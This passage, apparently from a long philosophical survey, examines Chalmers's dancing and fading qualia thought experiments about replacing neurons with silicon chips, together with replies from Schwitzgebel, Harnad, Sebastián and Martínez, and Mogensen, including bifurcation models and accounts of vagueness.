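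The argument is another reductio. Chalmers assumes that inverted qualia are naturally possible, so that Dave sees an apple as red while his silicon isomorph sees it as blue. He again imagines replacing Dave's neurons with chips, but considers only the stages at which the brain is 10 percent silicon, 20 percent, and so on. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable steps to lead from one to the other. So at least two neighbouring stages must involve experiences that a person who had both could tell apart.

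The number of steps matters. Suppose red and blue are 50 units apart on a made-up scale, and people notice any difference of at least 1 unit. If ten steps cover the distance, at least one of them covers 5 units or more, which is easy to notice. With a hundred steps, each could cover half a unit, and nobody would notice any of them. Replacing one neuron at a time would therefore be useless for this argument.

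The steps cannot be too large either. If a surgeon replaced half of Dave's brain at once, one could reasonably say that this created a new person. The new person would never have seen the apple as red, so it would be no surprise if they noticed no change. Chalmers thinks steps of 20 or 25 percent might still avoid this problem, so the steps need not be exactly 10 percent.

### Flipping the switch

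For simplicity, Chalmers takes the two neighbouring stages to be Dave, the original person, and a system called Bill. Bill's brain is like Dave's except that a silicon circuit does the work of one small region. Chalmers supposes that Bill sees the apple as blue. Bill's experience might be closer to Dave's, but the argument requires only a noticeable difference.

The surgeon now builds a copy of Bill's silicon circuit and installs it in Dave's head as a backup. Both circuits receive the same inputs, so they stay in corresponding states. A switch determines which one affects the rest of the brain.

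While the neural circuit is in use, Dave presumably sees red, because the silicon backup has no effect on his other brain processes. When the surgeon flips the switch, the silicon circuit takes over. Dave is now physically like Bill, apart from an idle piece of neural tissue that the surgeon could destroy, so he must see blue, as Bill does. If the surgeon flips the switch back and forth, Chalmers says, red and blue will "dance" before Dave's eyes.

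Dave notices nothing. The silicon circuit sends the same signals that the neural one would have sent, so he carries on exactly as he would have without the switch. He does not exclaim or lose his train of thought. By the belief premise, he does not even privately judge that the apple has changed colour, although he may have been staring at it the whole time.

Chalmers finds this extremely implausible and concludes that the two circuits support the same experience. He assumes that a rational person who is paying attention can notice when his experience changes significantly. This assumption, which could be called the noticing principle, is related to the introspection premise but concerns a comparison between experiences at two times.

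The switch also provides an argument against absent qualia. If Robot had no experience, two neighbouring stages between Dave and Robot would have noticeably different experiences. Switching between them would change Dave's experience of the apple from vivid to dull and back, again without him noticing.

### The gaps Chalmers admits

The argument does not rule out very mild inversions. Between a dark red and a slightly darker red there may be nine shades, each indistinguishable from the next, so all ten steps could go unnoticed. Chalmers replies that colour experience probably depends mostly on a small area of the visual cortex. The surgeon could then replace that whole area in one step, so even the mildest noticeable inversion would happen all at once. He also thinks it would be odd if the laws of nature allowed small inversions but no large ones.

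Colours at the edge of Dave's visual field might also flip unnoticed, because he is not attending to them. But if the principle held for attended colours, a red that had flipped to green at the edge would presumably have to turn back to red whenever he attended to it.

The experiment also cannot rule out that speed determines whether something looks red or blue, because a circuit from an isomorph that runs much faster or slower than Dave would not work in his head until the surgeon adjusted its speed. This limitation applies to the clerk with his sheet of paper, who needs about 3,200 years for each new row. If a row stands for one millisecond of brain activity, his system runs about a hundred trillion times slower than Dave's brain. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary for a change of speed to invert colours when nothing else can.

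Finally, two physically identical people might see different colours because one was born in the Southern Hemisphere and the other in the Northern. The argument does not rule this out, because switching Dave's circuit does not change his past. But an opponent who relied on this possibility would have to believe that a distant event can affect present experience without leaving any trace in the brain, which Chalmers also finds hard to believe.

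### Whether our own qualia are dancing

Chalmers argues that if qualia depended on material, our own might be dancing now. The molecules in a neuron constantly move and change while the neuron keeps doing the same job. Evolution tends to keep the job stable because an animal's survival depends on it, but survival does not depend on molecular details that don't affect the job. Chalmers sees no principled reason why changes in these details could not turn red into blue if replacing neurons with silicon can. People doubt that this is happening because they assume they would notice, but anyone who accepts that Dave's colours can flip unnoticed has given up that assumption.

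Opponents who think experience depends on the chemistry of neurons have another reason to doubt Chalmers's worry. They can say that replacing one potassium ion with another leaves the chemistry unchanged, while replacing a neuron with a chip does not. They would therefore expect colours to stay the same in a living brain, whether or not anyone would notice a change. The worry is more serious for someone who believes that some detail of the material matters but cannot say which, because that detail might be one that changes from moment to moment.

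### Changes that people miss

People often fail to notice large changes in a scene, a phenomenon called change blindness. In an experiment that the psychologists Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin published in 1998, an experimenter stopped pedestrians on a university campus and asked for directions. During the conversation, two people carrying a door walked between them, and a second experimenter took the first one's place while the door blocked the pedestrian's view. Only 7 of the 15 pedestrians noticed that they were now talking to someone else. In another version, the experimenters dressed as construction workers, and 4 of 12 noticed.

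Schwitzgebel used cases like this against the dancing qualia argument in 2010. Chalmers had noted that many such cases depend on inattention, but a pedestrian giving directions is surely paying some attention to the person asking. Schwitzgebel admits it is hard to say what counts as the target of attention here. The pedestrians may have been thinking about the route and hardly looking at the face.

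Failing to notice a change is also different from being unable to notice it. A pedestrian who knew a swap was coming would catch it easily, because the second experimenter's face produces different signals in the brain. Dave could not catch the flip even if the surgeon told him exactly when it would happen. The noticing principle is only that people *can* notice significant changes, so the pedestrians are not counterexamples. If they had hardly taken in the first face, their experience may not even have changed much.

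Schwitzgebel also gave an early version of his point about unchanged signals, which is harder to answer. He compared the switch to the sceptical story of a brain in a vat, where a computer sends the brain the same signals a real world would. We would expect such a brain to be deceived, and someone who already suspects that experience depends on more than signals should likewise expect Dave to miss the change.

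### A change of experience and an experience of change

In *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) agree that it would be very implausible for someone to experience dancing colours and report no change. But they argue that flipping the switch changes which experience occurs without giving anyone an experience of the change, a distinction they think Chalmers overlooks. Similarly, when a night guard hands over to a day guard at dawn, the first guard's last sight is of darkness and the second guard's first sight is of light, but neither sees it get light.

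They call the whole system of brain and body CarboBob when their patient Bob's own visual cortex is connected, and SiliBob when a silicon cortex is connected instead. CarboBob sees the apple as red, and SiliBob sees it as blue. They ask whether the newly connected system experiences any change, and say that Chalmers gives no reason to think it does. They suspect he was misled by picturing the rest of the brain as an inner viewer that receives colours from one cortex or the other. Without a visual cortex, the rest of the brain could not see anything.

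Chalmers could answer that one person is present throughout, which is why he limits the replacement to about a tenth of the brain. Nobody thinks that a patient who loses more than a tenth of the brain in epilepsy surgery has been replaced by a different person. In reply to people who find it natural to think that one person persists, van Heuveln and colleagues describe a version in which each flip destroys Bob's whole brain and creates a copy in the other material. SiliBob could then have existed without any CarboBob before him, so he would not notice that CarboBob had seen red. But Chalmers already allows that exchanging half a brain might create a new person who notices nothing, so the whole-brain version does not show what happens when only a tenth changes.

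Their argument from memory is better, and it works even if Bob remains the same person. To notice that the apple has changed colour, he has to compare how it looks now with how he remembers it looking. Van Heuveln and colleagues argue that remembering a colour reactivates some of the mechanisms in the visual cortex that were active when the person saw it. SiliBob uses a silicon cortex both to see the apple and to remember it, so he sees and remembers it as blue and doesn't notice a change.

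If this account of memory is right, Bob's mistake is smaller than Joe's. Bob correctly judges that the apple looks the way he now remembers it looking, and is wrong only about what he experienced before the flip. Joe is wrong about the colour he is experiencing as he speaks.

The argument is less convincing for the instant of the flip. Someone who watches a traffic light turn from red to green seems to see it change without first recalling the red. Suppose an experience takes a fifth of a second. One of Bob's experiences could then begin with the neural cortex and end with the silicon one, and it might include the change. Van Heuveln and colleagues answer any such suggestion by arguing that SiliBob's experience depends on his physical state, which would be the same if he had been connected all along. His state at a single moment would be the same, but a fifth-of-a-second process that spans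 the flip would be part neural and part silicon. If experience depends on the whole process, Bob might see the apple change colour and be unable to say so, which all sides find incredible.

### Feeling compared with motion

Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, argues that feeling may be like motion, which a computer can simulate without producing. A computer can simulate the solar system as closely as anyone likes, but nothing inside it orbits anything. Chalmers accepts that many properties depend on more than organization. In a passage Harnad quotes, Chalmers says that if pieces of metal gradually replaced the parts involved in digestion, with the same causal pattern, digestion would eventually stop.

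Harnad asks why feeling should be different from motion. Anyone can see that a simulated planet does not move, but only the one who feels can tell whether there is feeling. If feeling depends on a system's physical dynamics, switching between two systems with the same organization might turn it on and off. The person could not report this, because Chalmers has stipulated that the person's behaviour stays the same. Harnad therefore thinks that Chalmers's conclusion only restates his premise. He argues that a stipulation cannot rule out beings that behave just as we do without feeling, but he does not claim that such beings are possible. He also does not claim that experience requires neurons, since other materials might have the right dynamics.

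The stipulation establishes less than Harnad suggests. It implies that Dave will not report a change, but Chalmers also needs the noticing principle to conclude that there was no change. Chalmers can also explain why feeling differs from digestion. Dave has beliefs about his experience, and Chalmers's argument is about how badly wrong they would be if it changed without his noticing. A metal stomach that has stopped digesting has no such beliefs, so it is not mistaken about anything.

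Harnad says that only the person who undergoes the flip could detect it. If that person does detect it, then like Searle's patient, he has a thought that nothing in his brain seems to support. An unnoticed flip is easier to accept when all feeling stops, because nobody is there to notice the gap. But Mogensen points out that the person in Chalmers's story is conscious throughout.

In *On Chalmers' "principle of organizational invariance" and his "dancing qualia" and "fading qualia" thought experiments*, William Greenberg (1998) grants that the principle is intelligible and could be true, but claims that neither thought experiment supports it. His claim is stronger than the objections to the switch can justify. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that inverted qualia are naturally possible, and a 10 percent chance that a colour could flip unnoticed in front of an attentive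 person. If Chalmers's steps are correct, inverted qualia are possible only if such unnoticed flips are too, so the reader has to change at least one of these numbers. The reader gains some reason to believe the principle if they lower the first number at all, but none if they just raise the second to 50.

### Why the order of the two arguments matters

In 1995, Chalmers still considered the dancing qualia argument stronger than the fading qualia argument. He wrote that an opponent might accept Joe's case, but that dancing qualia were "an order of magnitude more difficult to accept". In the dancing case, the person's experience changes suddenly and strikingly, but they cannot notice it.

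By 2010 Chalmers had reversed his ranking and considered the fading qualia argument stronger than the dancing qualia argument. The objection from memory gives one reason to agree. It explains how Bob could miss a change between two times, but not how Joe could be wrong about a colour he is looking at now. Change blindness has the same limit, since it also concerns changes over time.

The reversal weakens the support for half of the principle of organizational invariance. Someone who accepts the fading qualia argument and doubts the dancing qualia argument should believe that silicon isomorphs are conscious but be unsure what their experiences are like.

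### Schneider's chip test

Chalmers mentions that surgeons could in principle install the switch in his own head and let him report what happens. He sees no point in this, because he knows he would report a constant red. Yet he also says that he would be more convinced afterward, and that the evidence would be hard to dispute. These claims conflict, because a report he would give in any case is no evidence for either view.

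The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed a chip test, which would use gradual replacement and is meant to determine whether a particular kind of chip can support consciousness. Surgeons would replace parts of a person's brain with such chips, one at a time, and check at each stage whether any experience had disappeared.

David Udell and Schwitzgebel objected in 2021 that the person's report could not settle the matter. Schwitzgebel later adapted their reasoning to the fading argument, objecting that someone who distrusts an all-silicon patient has no better reason to trust one whose brain is mostly silicon.

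Any chip that accurately copies the neurons' outputs will leave the patient's report unchanged, even if nobody designed it to deceive her. Replacing the neurons slowly does not help her notice a change either, since people may miss a slow change more easily than a sudden one.

Real chips would probably be imperfect copies, so a patient's report might change. If she said that the left half of the room had disappeared, the surgeons would have good reason to remove the chips. But they would have learned only that these chips failed to replace the neurons, and better ones might succeed. If she said that everything looked normal, they would know that the implant worked well enough for her to see and describe the room. A doubter could accept that and still ask whether she was consciously experiencing what she described.

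## Experience that vanishes in a single step

Someone who believes in absent qualia but finds Joe implausible can reject the continuity premise instead. On this view, experience stays vivid through much of the operation and then vanishes when the surgeon replaces one more neuron. Nobody in the series mistakes dim experience for bright, so the introspection premise can be true. Chalmers thinks this would require a break in the laws of nature. Sebastián and Martínez reply that a smooth law could produce a sudden loss. Mogensen argues that a sudden loss would be no stranger than what happens to a sentence when the writing gets too faint.

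### A smooth equation with a sudden drop

In *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia* (2024), Sebastián and Martínez argue that philosophers too readily assume that an abrupt change must have an abrupt cause. They accept the assumption for the moment-to-moment behaviour of a system that obeys continuous equations. But where a system settles is often what matters, because it spends most of its time there. An arbitrarily small change in the underlying conditions can abruptly change where it settles.

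Their example is a measure of the vividness of someone's experience, H, which obeys this equation:

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

The left side is the rate at which H changes over time, and L corresponds to the number of active neurons in the brain. L cannot be the number itself, because the drop happens when L is below zero. For example, L could be 0 when Dave has all his neurons and fall steadily to −0.5 when he has none.

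H stops changing when the right side equals zero. This happens at H = 0, and also when L + H² − H⁴ = 0, which gives

H² = (1 ± √(1 + 4L)) / 2

The plus sign gives a stable resting value, to which H returns after a small disturbance. The minus sign gives a tipping point. H moves to the vivid resting value if it is above the tipping point and falls towards zero if it is below.

| Neurons replaced | L | Vivid resting value of H | Tipping point |
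|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.10 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| 40% | −0.20 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| 48% | −0.24 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 52% | −0.26 | none | none |

At L = −0.25 the resting value and the tipping point meet. Below that, the number under the root is negative, so zero is the only resting value left.

The point where they meet is a bifurcation, because a smooth change in L makes a stable state disappear there. A marble in a shallow dent on a tray behaves similarly. As someone slowly tilts the tray, the marble shifts a little towards the lower rim of the dent. At a certain angle the dent no longer has a lowest point, and the marble rolls away. *Psychiatric Illnesses as Disorders of Network Dynamics* (2018) describes bifurcations as very common in nonlinear systems such as the brain. The table shows a saddle-node bifurcation, in which two resting states collide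 and disappear. This type also occurs in the brain models that *Whole-brain models to explore altered states of consciousness from the bottom up* (2020) discusses.

### How sudden the drop would be

Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think vividness obeys an equation like this. They say only that we should not assume it doesn't.

Some evidence connects bifurcations with consciousness. In *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access*, Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues (2025) link a bifurcation to the brain activity that accompanies conscious access. But a bifurcation in brain activity depends on the signals that neurons send one another. Chips that sent the same signals would reproduce the bifurcation, and activity in the half-silicon brain would go on as before. Sebastián and Martínez need a bifurcation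 that depends on how many of the cells are living neurons, even when the signals stay the same.

They could reply that they don't have to show the equation is true. Chalmers claimed that sudden loss requires a discontinuous law, so a single smooth law that produces sudden loss would refute him. It is doubtful that their equation produces sudden loss. Mogensen points out that H still passes through every value on its way from 0.71 to zero, as one would expect from Chalmers's footnote on nonlinear dynamics. He adds that without further assumptions, nobody can say whether the fall is fast or slow.

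The equation shows how much depends on those assumptions. With 100 billion neurons, each replacement lowers L by five trillionths. Suppose the surgeon stops just after the replacement that takes L below −0.25. H then stays close to 0.71 for at least 700,000 units of time, and later falls from 0.63 to 0.32 in about 13 units. If a unit is a millisecond, the patient's experience stays vivid for nearly 12 minutes and then loses half its strength in about a hundredth of a second, which is too short for him to form a false belief about it. If a unit is a second, his experience stays vivid for eight days and then takes about 13 seconds to lose half its strength. During those seconds he is in Joe's position, calling the uniforms bright while his experience of them dims.

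The patient's experience also fades somewhat before the drop. He has lost 15 percent of his vividness when 40 percent of his neurons have been replaced, and nearly 30 percent just before the drop. Since these are resting values, he could remain in that state for years and still insist that nothing had changed. He would be a milder version of Joe. Sebastián and Martínez could largely avoid this problem by choosing another equation in which the vivid resting value barely moves before it disappears, but an equation chosen for that purpose would need even more independent support.

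The stability of certain values of H does change abruptly at the bifurcation. Mogensen replies that stability is arguably not a magnitude, so this is compatible with Chalmers's claim that in all known cases one magnitude depends continuously on another. He also considers whether a person might be conscious only while some quantity in the brain is at a stable resting value. He answers that the quantity cannot be H, because any vividness above zero means that there is experience, whether or not that value is stable. He cannot see what other quantity would lose its stability because there was less neural tissue, while the brain's functional organization stayed the same.

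### Fainter and fainter handwriting

Mogensen defends sudden loss with an analogy. He imagines writing in pencil that someone named Teru is wearing bright yellow socks, then repeating the sentence line after line, pressing more lightly each time, until the pencil leaves no mark. The writing gets fainter down the page, but every legible sentence describes the socks as equally bright. When the pencil stops leaving a mark, the description ends all at once.

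In philosophers' terms, the pencil marks are the vehicle, and what they represent is the content. Experiences also have content. When Dave sees a yellow triangle on a player's jersey, his experience represents something yellow and triangular, but presumably the experience itself is neither. Mogensen proposes that the surgery gradually degrades the vehicle of Dave's experience without changing its content. A patient with many chips in his brain would still experience the uniforms as bright red. Eventually one more replacement would leave the vehicle too degraded to support any content, and his vivid experience would stop.

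This patient is right about the colours he experiences, but he might still miss some difference that the degraded vehicle makes to what his experience is like. Mogensen argues that such a mistake would not be baffling. G. E. Moore suggested in 1903 that when people try to attend to their experience of a blue sky, they end up attending to the blue of the sky. Gilbert Harman and Michael Tye later concluded that people can never be directly aware, through introspection, of anything in an experience apart from what it represents. Mogensen relies on a weaker thesis, weak transparency, that such awareness is rare or difficult. If this thesis is true, we should not expect the patient to notice that the vehicle has changed.

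Chalmers is not well placed to object to the link between experience and content. Mogensen lists him among the philosophers who identify what an experience is like with certain of its representational properties. On that view, if Joe's experience has the same properties of this kind as Dave's, it is just like Dave's, and Joe is not mistaken.

The analogy depends on the content surviving while the vehicle degrades, but in many familiar cases the content degrades too. If someone makes copies of copies of a photograph, the fine lines disappear long before the picture does. If experience worked like this, neighbouring shades of red would merge before the colour vanished, and the patient would be wrong to say they looked different. Experience might instead be more like a digital television broadcast, in which the picture can stay sharp as the signal weakens, then break up over a narrow range of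 signal strength. The half-silicon brain gives some support to this comparison, because its signals remain as precise as Dave's and it can still distinguish every shade.

But if the signals are as good as ever, it is less clear what has degraded, since only the amount of living tissue has decreased. Someone who already thinks that experience requires brain activity can compare this loss to lighter pressure on the pencil, but anyone else will see no degradation in the signals. Mogensen offers the analogy mainly to people who already hold the biological view. If they think that replacing a particular neuron could determine whether a system still has a brain, as some theories of vagueness imply, they can also accept that vivid experience stops at the same point.

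Chalmers could object that readers' conventions determine which marks count as a sentence, so no law of nature picks out the last legible line. On his view, experience is a further property that laws of nature connect with the brain, so some law would have to pick out the last neuron. A physicalist who thinks experience is a kind of brain activity needs no such law, just as no extra law is needed to make liquid H₂O water. The analogy therefore gives this physicalist a good reason to doubt the continuity premise, but gives a property dualist much less reason.

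### Blinking on demand

Chalmers also objected that the surgeon could make experience blink in and out "on demand", but this is not possible under Sebastián and Martínez's equation. Zero is a stable resting value for H whenever L is negative, so once H has fallen close to zero, putting the last neuron back does not raise it again. On the illustrative scale, the surgeon would have to restore all of Dave's neurons before H could recover.

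That avoids the blinking, but it has the odd consequence that two patients with the same neurons, chips and signals can differ in experience. Suppose a surgeon replaces 40 percent of one patient's neurons. She replaces 60 percent of another's, waits for his experience to disappear, and then restores neurons until only the same 40 percent are replaced. By the equation, the first patient has vivid experience and the second has almost none. Either some physical difference that never affects the signals records what happened to them, or their experience depends on a past that left no trace in their brains.

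Mogensen's analogy does allow experience to blink on and off. If one faint stroke makes a sentence legible, someone with a pencil and eraser can make the sentence legible and illegible by turns. Mogensen replies that ordinary experience may blink too. He cites Rufin VanRullen (2016) and Michael Herzog and colleagues (2020) as evidence that conscious experience may consist of discrete frames with gaps between them.

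Herzog and colleagues base their argument on postdictive effects, in which a later event changes how an earlier one appears. In a well-known demonstration, a red dot flashes on a screen and then a green dot flashes beside it. People often see one dot that moves across and turns green on the way, although their brains had no information about the second colour until the second flash. This suggests the brain may wait for more information before it determines what the person experiences, in which case experience could come in separate instalments.

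Nobody would notice gaps in which all experience stopped, and the world need not look jerky if experience came in frames. A film consists of still pictures, yet it can show a ball moving smoothly. *Consciousness & Continuity* similarly distinguishes continuity in what an experience represents from continuity in what the experience is like. Hearing a pitch rise gradually does not settle whether the hearing itself is unbroken.

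In *Experience and Time*, Ian Phillips gives a reason to doubt the frames. He argues that the temporal structure of experience cannot systematically differ from that of the things people seem to perceive, so an experience of unbroken motion could not regularly consist of separate pieces. One of his premises is that people who have a certain kind of experience are always in a position to know that they have it. This is close to the introspection premise, so someone who accepts that premise for Chalmers's reasons may also find Phillips's argument attractive.

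Even if experience does come in discrete frames, that answers only part of Chalmers's objection. It would be less strange for experience to switch on and off abruptly, but still strange for one neuron to control the switching. The brain's processing presumably changes between ordinary frames, but it stays the same when the surgeon replaces the crucial neuron with a chip.

Ordinary gaps would also last only a fraction of a second, whereas the surgeon could leave the chip in for an hour. Harnad objects that Chalmers gives no reason why a flip could not be as great as the difference between "mental day and nonmental night". After such a flip, the patient would cheer through the second half of the game without experiencing any of it. Once he had his neuron back, he would seem to remember the bright uniforms. He would be wrong about the past hour but right about his present experience, so the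 introspection premise would still hold.

The premise would be false if only the patient's visual experience vanished, because he would still be conscious and would be wrong each time he said that he saw red. To keep the premise, someone who thinks experience vanishes suddenly has to say that all of the patient's experience vanishes at once, even if the surgeon replaces only the neurons that process vision.

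## A half-silicon brain that is neither clearly conscious nor clearly not

The handwriting analogy is a fallback for readers who believe that even vague words have sharp boundaries. Mogensen mainly argues against the two-outcomes premise, that experience along the series either vanishes in one step or first becomes dimmer and poorer. He thinks that partway through the operation, there may instead be no definite fact about whether the patient has Dave's vivid experience or none at all, although the patient definitely has no dim experience.

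### The bronze of Aristotle

Mogensen imagines a bronze statue of Aristotle on a pedestal. Admirers replace tiny parts of it with gold, always keeping the shape, until no bronze is left. At first there is clearly a bronze on the pedestal, and at the end there clearly isn't. Somewhere in between it is unclear whether there is one, and weighing the two metals would not settle the matter. But the shape never changes, so if there is a bronze there at all, it is a bronze of Aristotle and not of, say, Plato.

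In the operation on Dave, functional organization corresponds to the statue's shape, the neurons and chips to the metals, and the character of the experience to the person the statue depicts. The comparison fits a biological theory on which experience is essentially a pattern of activity in neural tissue, as water is essentially liquid H₂O. On this theory, the same pattern in silicon would not be experience, just as a drinkable, transparent liquid made of other molecules would not be water.

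Mogensen takes his description of the pattern from the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who associates conscious experience with a "coherent brain-scale assembly", in which distant groups of neurons synchronize, share information and encode a single representation. (Dehaene himself sees no reason why a simulation of the relevant brain structures would not be conscious.) Suppose that Dave's whole experience of the game, including the red uniforms, the shouting and the headache, is one such pattern. A different experience would be a different pattern. Replacing neurons with chips preserves the pattern, because the chips send the same signals. The replacement only makes it less clear that the pattern is one of *brain* activity, since nobody can say exactly how much of the active material has to be neural.

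The patient therefore never sees faded pink, since that would require another pattern and the surgeon never creates one. The argument also works for theories that require living material of any kind, because "living" has unclear cases too.

### Ten systems and three accounts of vagueness

Philosophers disagree about how to describe unclear cases. A series of ten systems, from Dave (system 1) to Robot (system 10), is enough to compare their accounts. Suppose that systems 1 to 3 clearly have brains, systems 8 to 10 clearly don't, and systems 4 to 7 are unclear. On the biological theory, whether each system has Dave's experience depends on whether its pattern counts as brain activity.

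On many accounts, a statement about an unclear case is neither true nor false, which philosophers call a truth-value gap. Under supervaluation, a method for identifying these gaps, a statement is true if it is true on every permissible way of making the vague word precise, false if it is false on all of them, and neither otherwise. In this example, the line between brains and non-brains can permissibly come after system 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7. System 5 has a brain if the line comes after 5, 6 or 7, but not if it comes after 3 or 4, so "System 5 has Dave's experience" is neither true nor false.

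Some supervaluationists add degrees of truth. They can say that the statement about system 5 is 0.6 true if all five lines count equally, because three of the five make it true.

Epistemicists, such as the philosopher Timothy Williamson, think instead that there is exactly one correct line, which nobody can find. The last column of the table shows the line after system 5 as an illustration.

| System | Supervaluation: "It has Dave's experience" | Degree of truth | Epistemicism |
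|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | true | 1 | true |
| 4 | neither | 0.8 | true |
| 5 | neither | 0.6 | true |
| 6 | neither | 0.4 | false |
| 7 | neither | 0.2 | false |
| 8 to 10 | false | 0 | false |

On the supervaluationist account, it is not true of any two neighbouring systems that the first has Dave's experience and the second doesn't. "System 5 has it and system 6 doesn't" is true only if the line falls between systems 5 and 6, so it is just 0.2 true. In a realistic series, 20 billion systems might be unclear cases, and each such statement would be true on only about one in 20 billion ways of drawing the line.

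Suppose Joe is system 5. On three of the five lines, he has Dave's experience, so he is right when he judges that the uniforms look bright red to him. On the other two, he has no experience, like Robot, so the introspection premise does not apply to him. None of the five lines makes him conscious of faded pink, so the statement "Joe is conscious and wrong about how the uniforms look to him" is false on all of them. The introspection premise can therefore be true even if Robot has no experience.

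Joe may still be wrong about whether he is *definitely* conscious. If Dave believes that he is definitely conscious, then by the belief premise Joe believes the same of himself, and his belief is false. Mogensen answers that Chalmers presents the introspection premise as a regularity found in familiar cases, and no familiar case is agreed to involve a being that is neither definitely conscious nor definitely not. The mistake is also much smaller than the one Chalmers described, since it does not concern any colour or sound.

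However, supervaluation makes it true that there is a pair of neighbouring systems at which Dave's experience disappears, because wherever one draws the line, some system has the experience and its neighbour lacks it. Yet no statement that names the pair is true. Taken literally, the claim that there is such a pair contradicts the continuity premise. The same reasoning makes it true that losing some single hair turns a person bald, but few people would think this reveals anything about hair. Mogensen offers the handwriting analogy to readers who are still worried.

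Epistemicists need that analogy more, because on their account there is a neuron whose replacement ends Dave's vivid experience. But they can allow that "conscious" is a precise word whose boundary coincides with the hidden boundary of "brain activity".

Degrees of truth differ from degrees of vividness, though the two are easy to confuse. If it is 0.4 true that system 6 has Dave's experience, the colours in question are still as bright as Dave's. The 0.4 also differs from a quantity of experience in Bostrom's sense, which measures how much experience exists rather than how true it is that any exists.

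### Replacing the visual neurons first

If, instead of choosing neurons at random, the surgeon replaces all the visual neurons and then stops, a believer in the biological theory would expect Joe to be definitely conscious but blind without knowing it, like someone with Anton's syndrome. The introspection premise rules out such a person, so the fading qualia argument would work again.

The statue does not help here, because if the admirers had replaced only Aristotle's head with gold, his torso would clearly still be bronze. Mogensen needs a further assumption, which he calls neural holism. Under this assumption, the part of a brain-wide pattern that encodes the shouting produces an experience of shouting only as part of a larger pattern of brain activity that combines information from many areas into one coherent representation.

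Under this assumption, Joe's hearing depends on the status of the whole network. He has all of Dave's experience if the network's activity still counts as brain activity, and none if it doesn't. If that is unclear, it is also unclear whether he hears, smells or sees anything. He cannot definitely hear the crowd while definitely not seeing the players.

This seems to imply that nobody could lose sight and keep hearing, yet damage to the visual cortex has exactly that effect. Mogensen answers that in a person with cortical blindness, the neurons for hearing and smell take part in a brain-wide pattern that contains no visual information. That pattern consists entirely of neural activity, so the person definitely has experience, though not visual experience. Joe's neurons for hearing and smell may be doing the same thing, but they take part in a pattern that includes visual information supplied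 by chips, so there is doubt about whether the whole pattern is brain activity.

The assumption has strange consequences. If enough of the network is still neural, Joe sees bright red even though every part of him that encodes colour is silicon. Someone who started out believing that silicon cannot support experience may find this hard to accept. And if so much of the network is silicon that Joe's headache has become a borderline case, the surgeon could give him a definite headache by disconnecting the visual chips, without doing anything to the neurons that encode the headache. This is because he would be left with an entirely neural pattern that lacks vision, like that of a person with cortical blindness.

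Mogensen supports neural holism by appealing to phenomenal holism. At any moment, a person's sights, sounds and pains seem to belong to one overall experience. According to phenomenal holism, this overall experience is basic, and each part is conscious only because it belongs to such a whole. Searle has described particular experiences as bumps or features in a single field of consciousness. A biological theorist might suppose that the overall experience is a brain-wide pattern and that its parts are the corresponding parts of that pattern. If so, neural holism follows.

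Mogensen's version is weaker than the one the philosopher Tim Bayne defends. On Mogensen's reading, Bayne denies that the very same pain could belong to two different overall experiences. Mogensen allows a headache to last while the rest of the experience changes, as long as the headache always belongs to some overall experience. He compares it to a sound wave, which can pass from air into water but always needs something to travel through.

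The main argument for phenomenal holism is that it explains why a person's experiences at one time are unified. Another conceivable explanation is that the parts are individually conscious and also combine, as singers in a choir can each be audible alone. Mogensen finds further support for holism in Dehaene's version of the global workspace theory, which makes consciousness depend on brain-wide activity. But the philosopher Geoffrey Lee has argued that even this theory is compatible with parts that are conscious in their own right.

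### Whether consciousness can have borderline cases

The truth-value-gap version of Mogensen's argument requires that a being could be neither definitely conscious nor definitely not. Many philosophers, including Chalmers, Searle and Tye, find this impossible. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, a review of Tye's 2021 book, explains the intuition by comparing consciousness to a light, which is still definitely a light even when it is dim.

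The obvious candidates for borderline consciousness seem to be clear cases of consciousness. Someone who wakes up groggy has a hazy experience, which is still an experience. Tye once suggested the example of a tone that gets quieter until the listener cannot tell whether it is there. He later gave up the example because the listener can hear the silence and so is conscious throughout.

Schwitzgebel now defends borderline consciousness, but he once could not make sense of it. In a 2009 blog post, *One reason I'm worried about my concept*, he wrote that he could picture someone gradually going bald, or a partly melted bottle hanging half out of a backpack, but not a being for which it was vague whether it had experience.

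Michael Antony developed the intuition into an argument in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008). We conceive of borderline baldness by imagining a row of people with less and less hair. Antony thinks nothing can play the role of hair for consciousness. Having a point of view won't do, because anything that has one is already conscious. The number of working neurons won't do either, because the ordinary concept of consciousness is neutral about whether neurons matter.

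Simon (2016) argues in *Vagueness and Zombies* that every borderline case has a description that shows a competent speaker why it is borderline. For "tall" among ordinary European men, "five feet ten" is such a description. But if zombies are conceivable, no physical description can show why a case is borderline for "conscious", because any such description might fit a being that definitely has no experience. Descriptions of falling asleep also fail, since experience might stop at an exact moment, even if no one knows when.

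Simon anticipates a reply much like Mogensen's. Suppose consciousness just is a brain oscillation of roughly 40 cycles per second. A being whose oscillation was borderline would then presumably be borderline conscious. Simon objects that this follows from the logic of the description, and that the meaning of "conscious" plays no part in explaining it. A biological theorist can accept that and still think the being is borderline conscious, but must then either reject Simon's general claim about vagueness or deny that zombies are conceivable.

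Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, argues that critics who find borderline consciousness inconceivable are asking for something contradictory. They want to imagine what it is like to be in a borderline state, but by definition such a state is not definitely like anything. People looking through a filter that shows only clearly bald men will never see a borderline case, but they should not conclude that there are none. He thinks Antony and Simon have shown, at most, that our concept of consciousness is incomplete. People in 1500 may have wrongly thought that lead shaded gradually into gold and that the line between living and non-living things was sharp, but their words still referred to real things.

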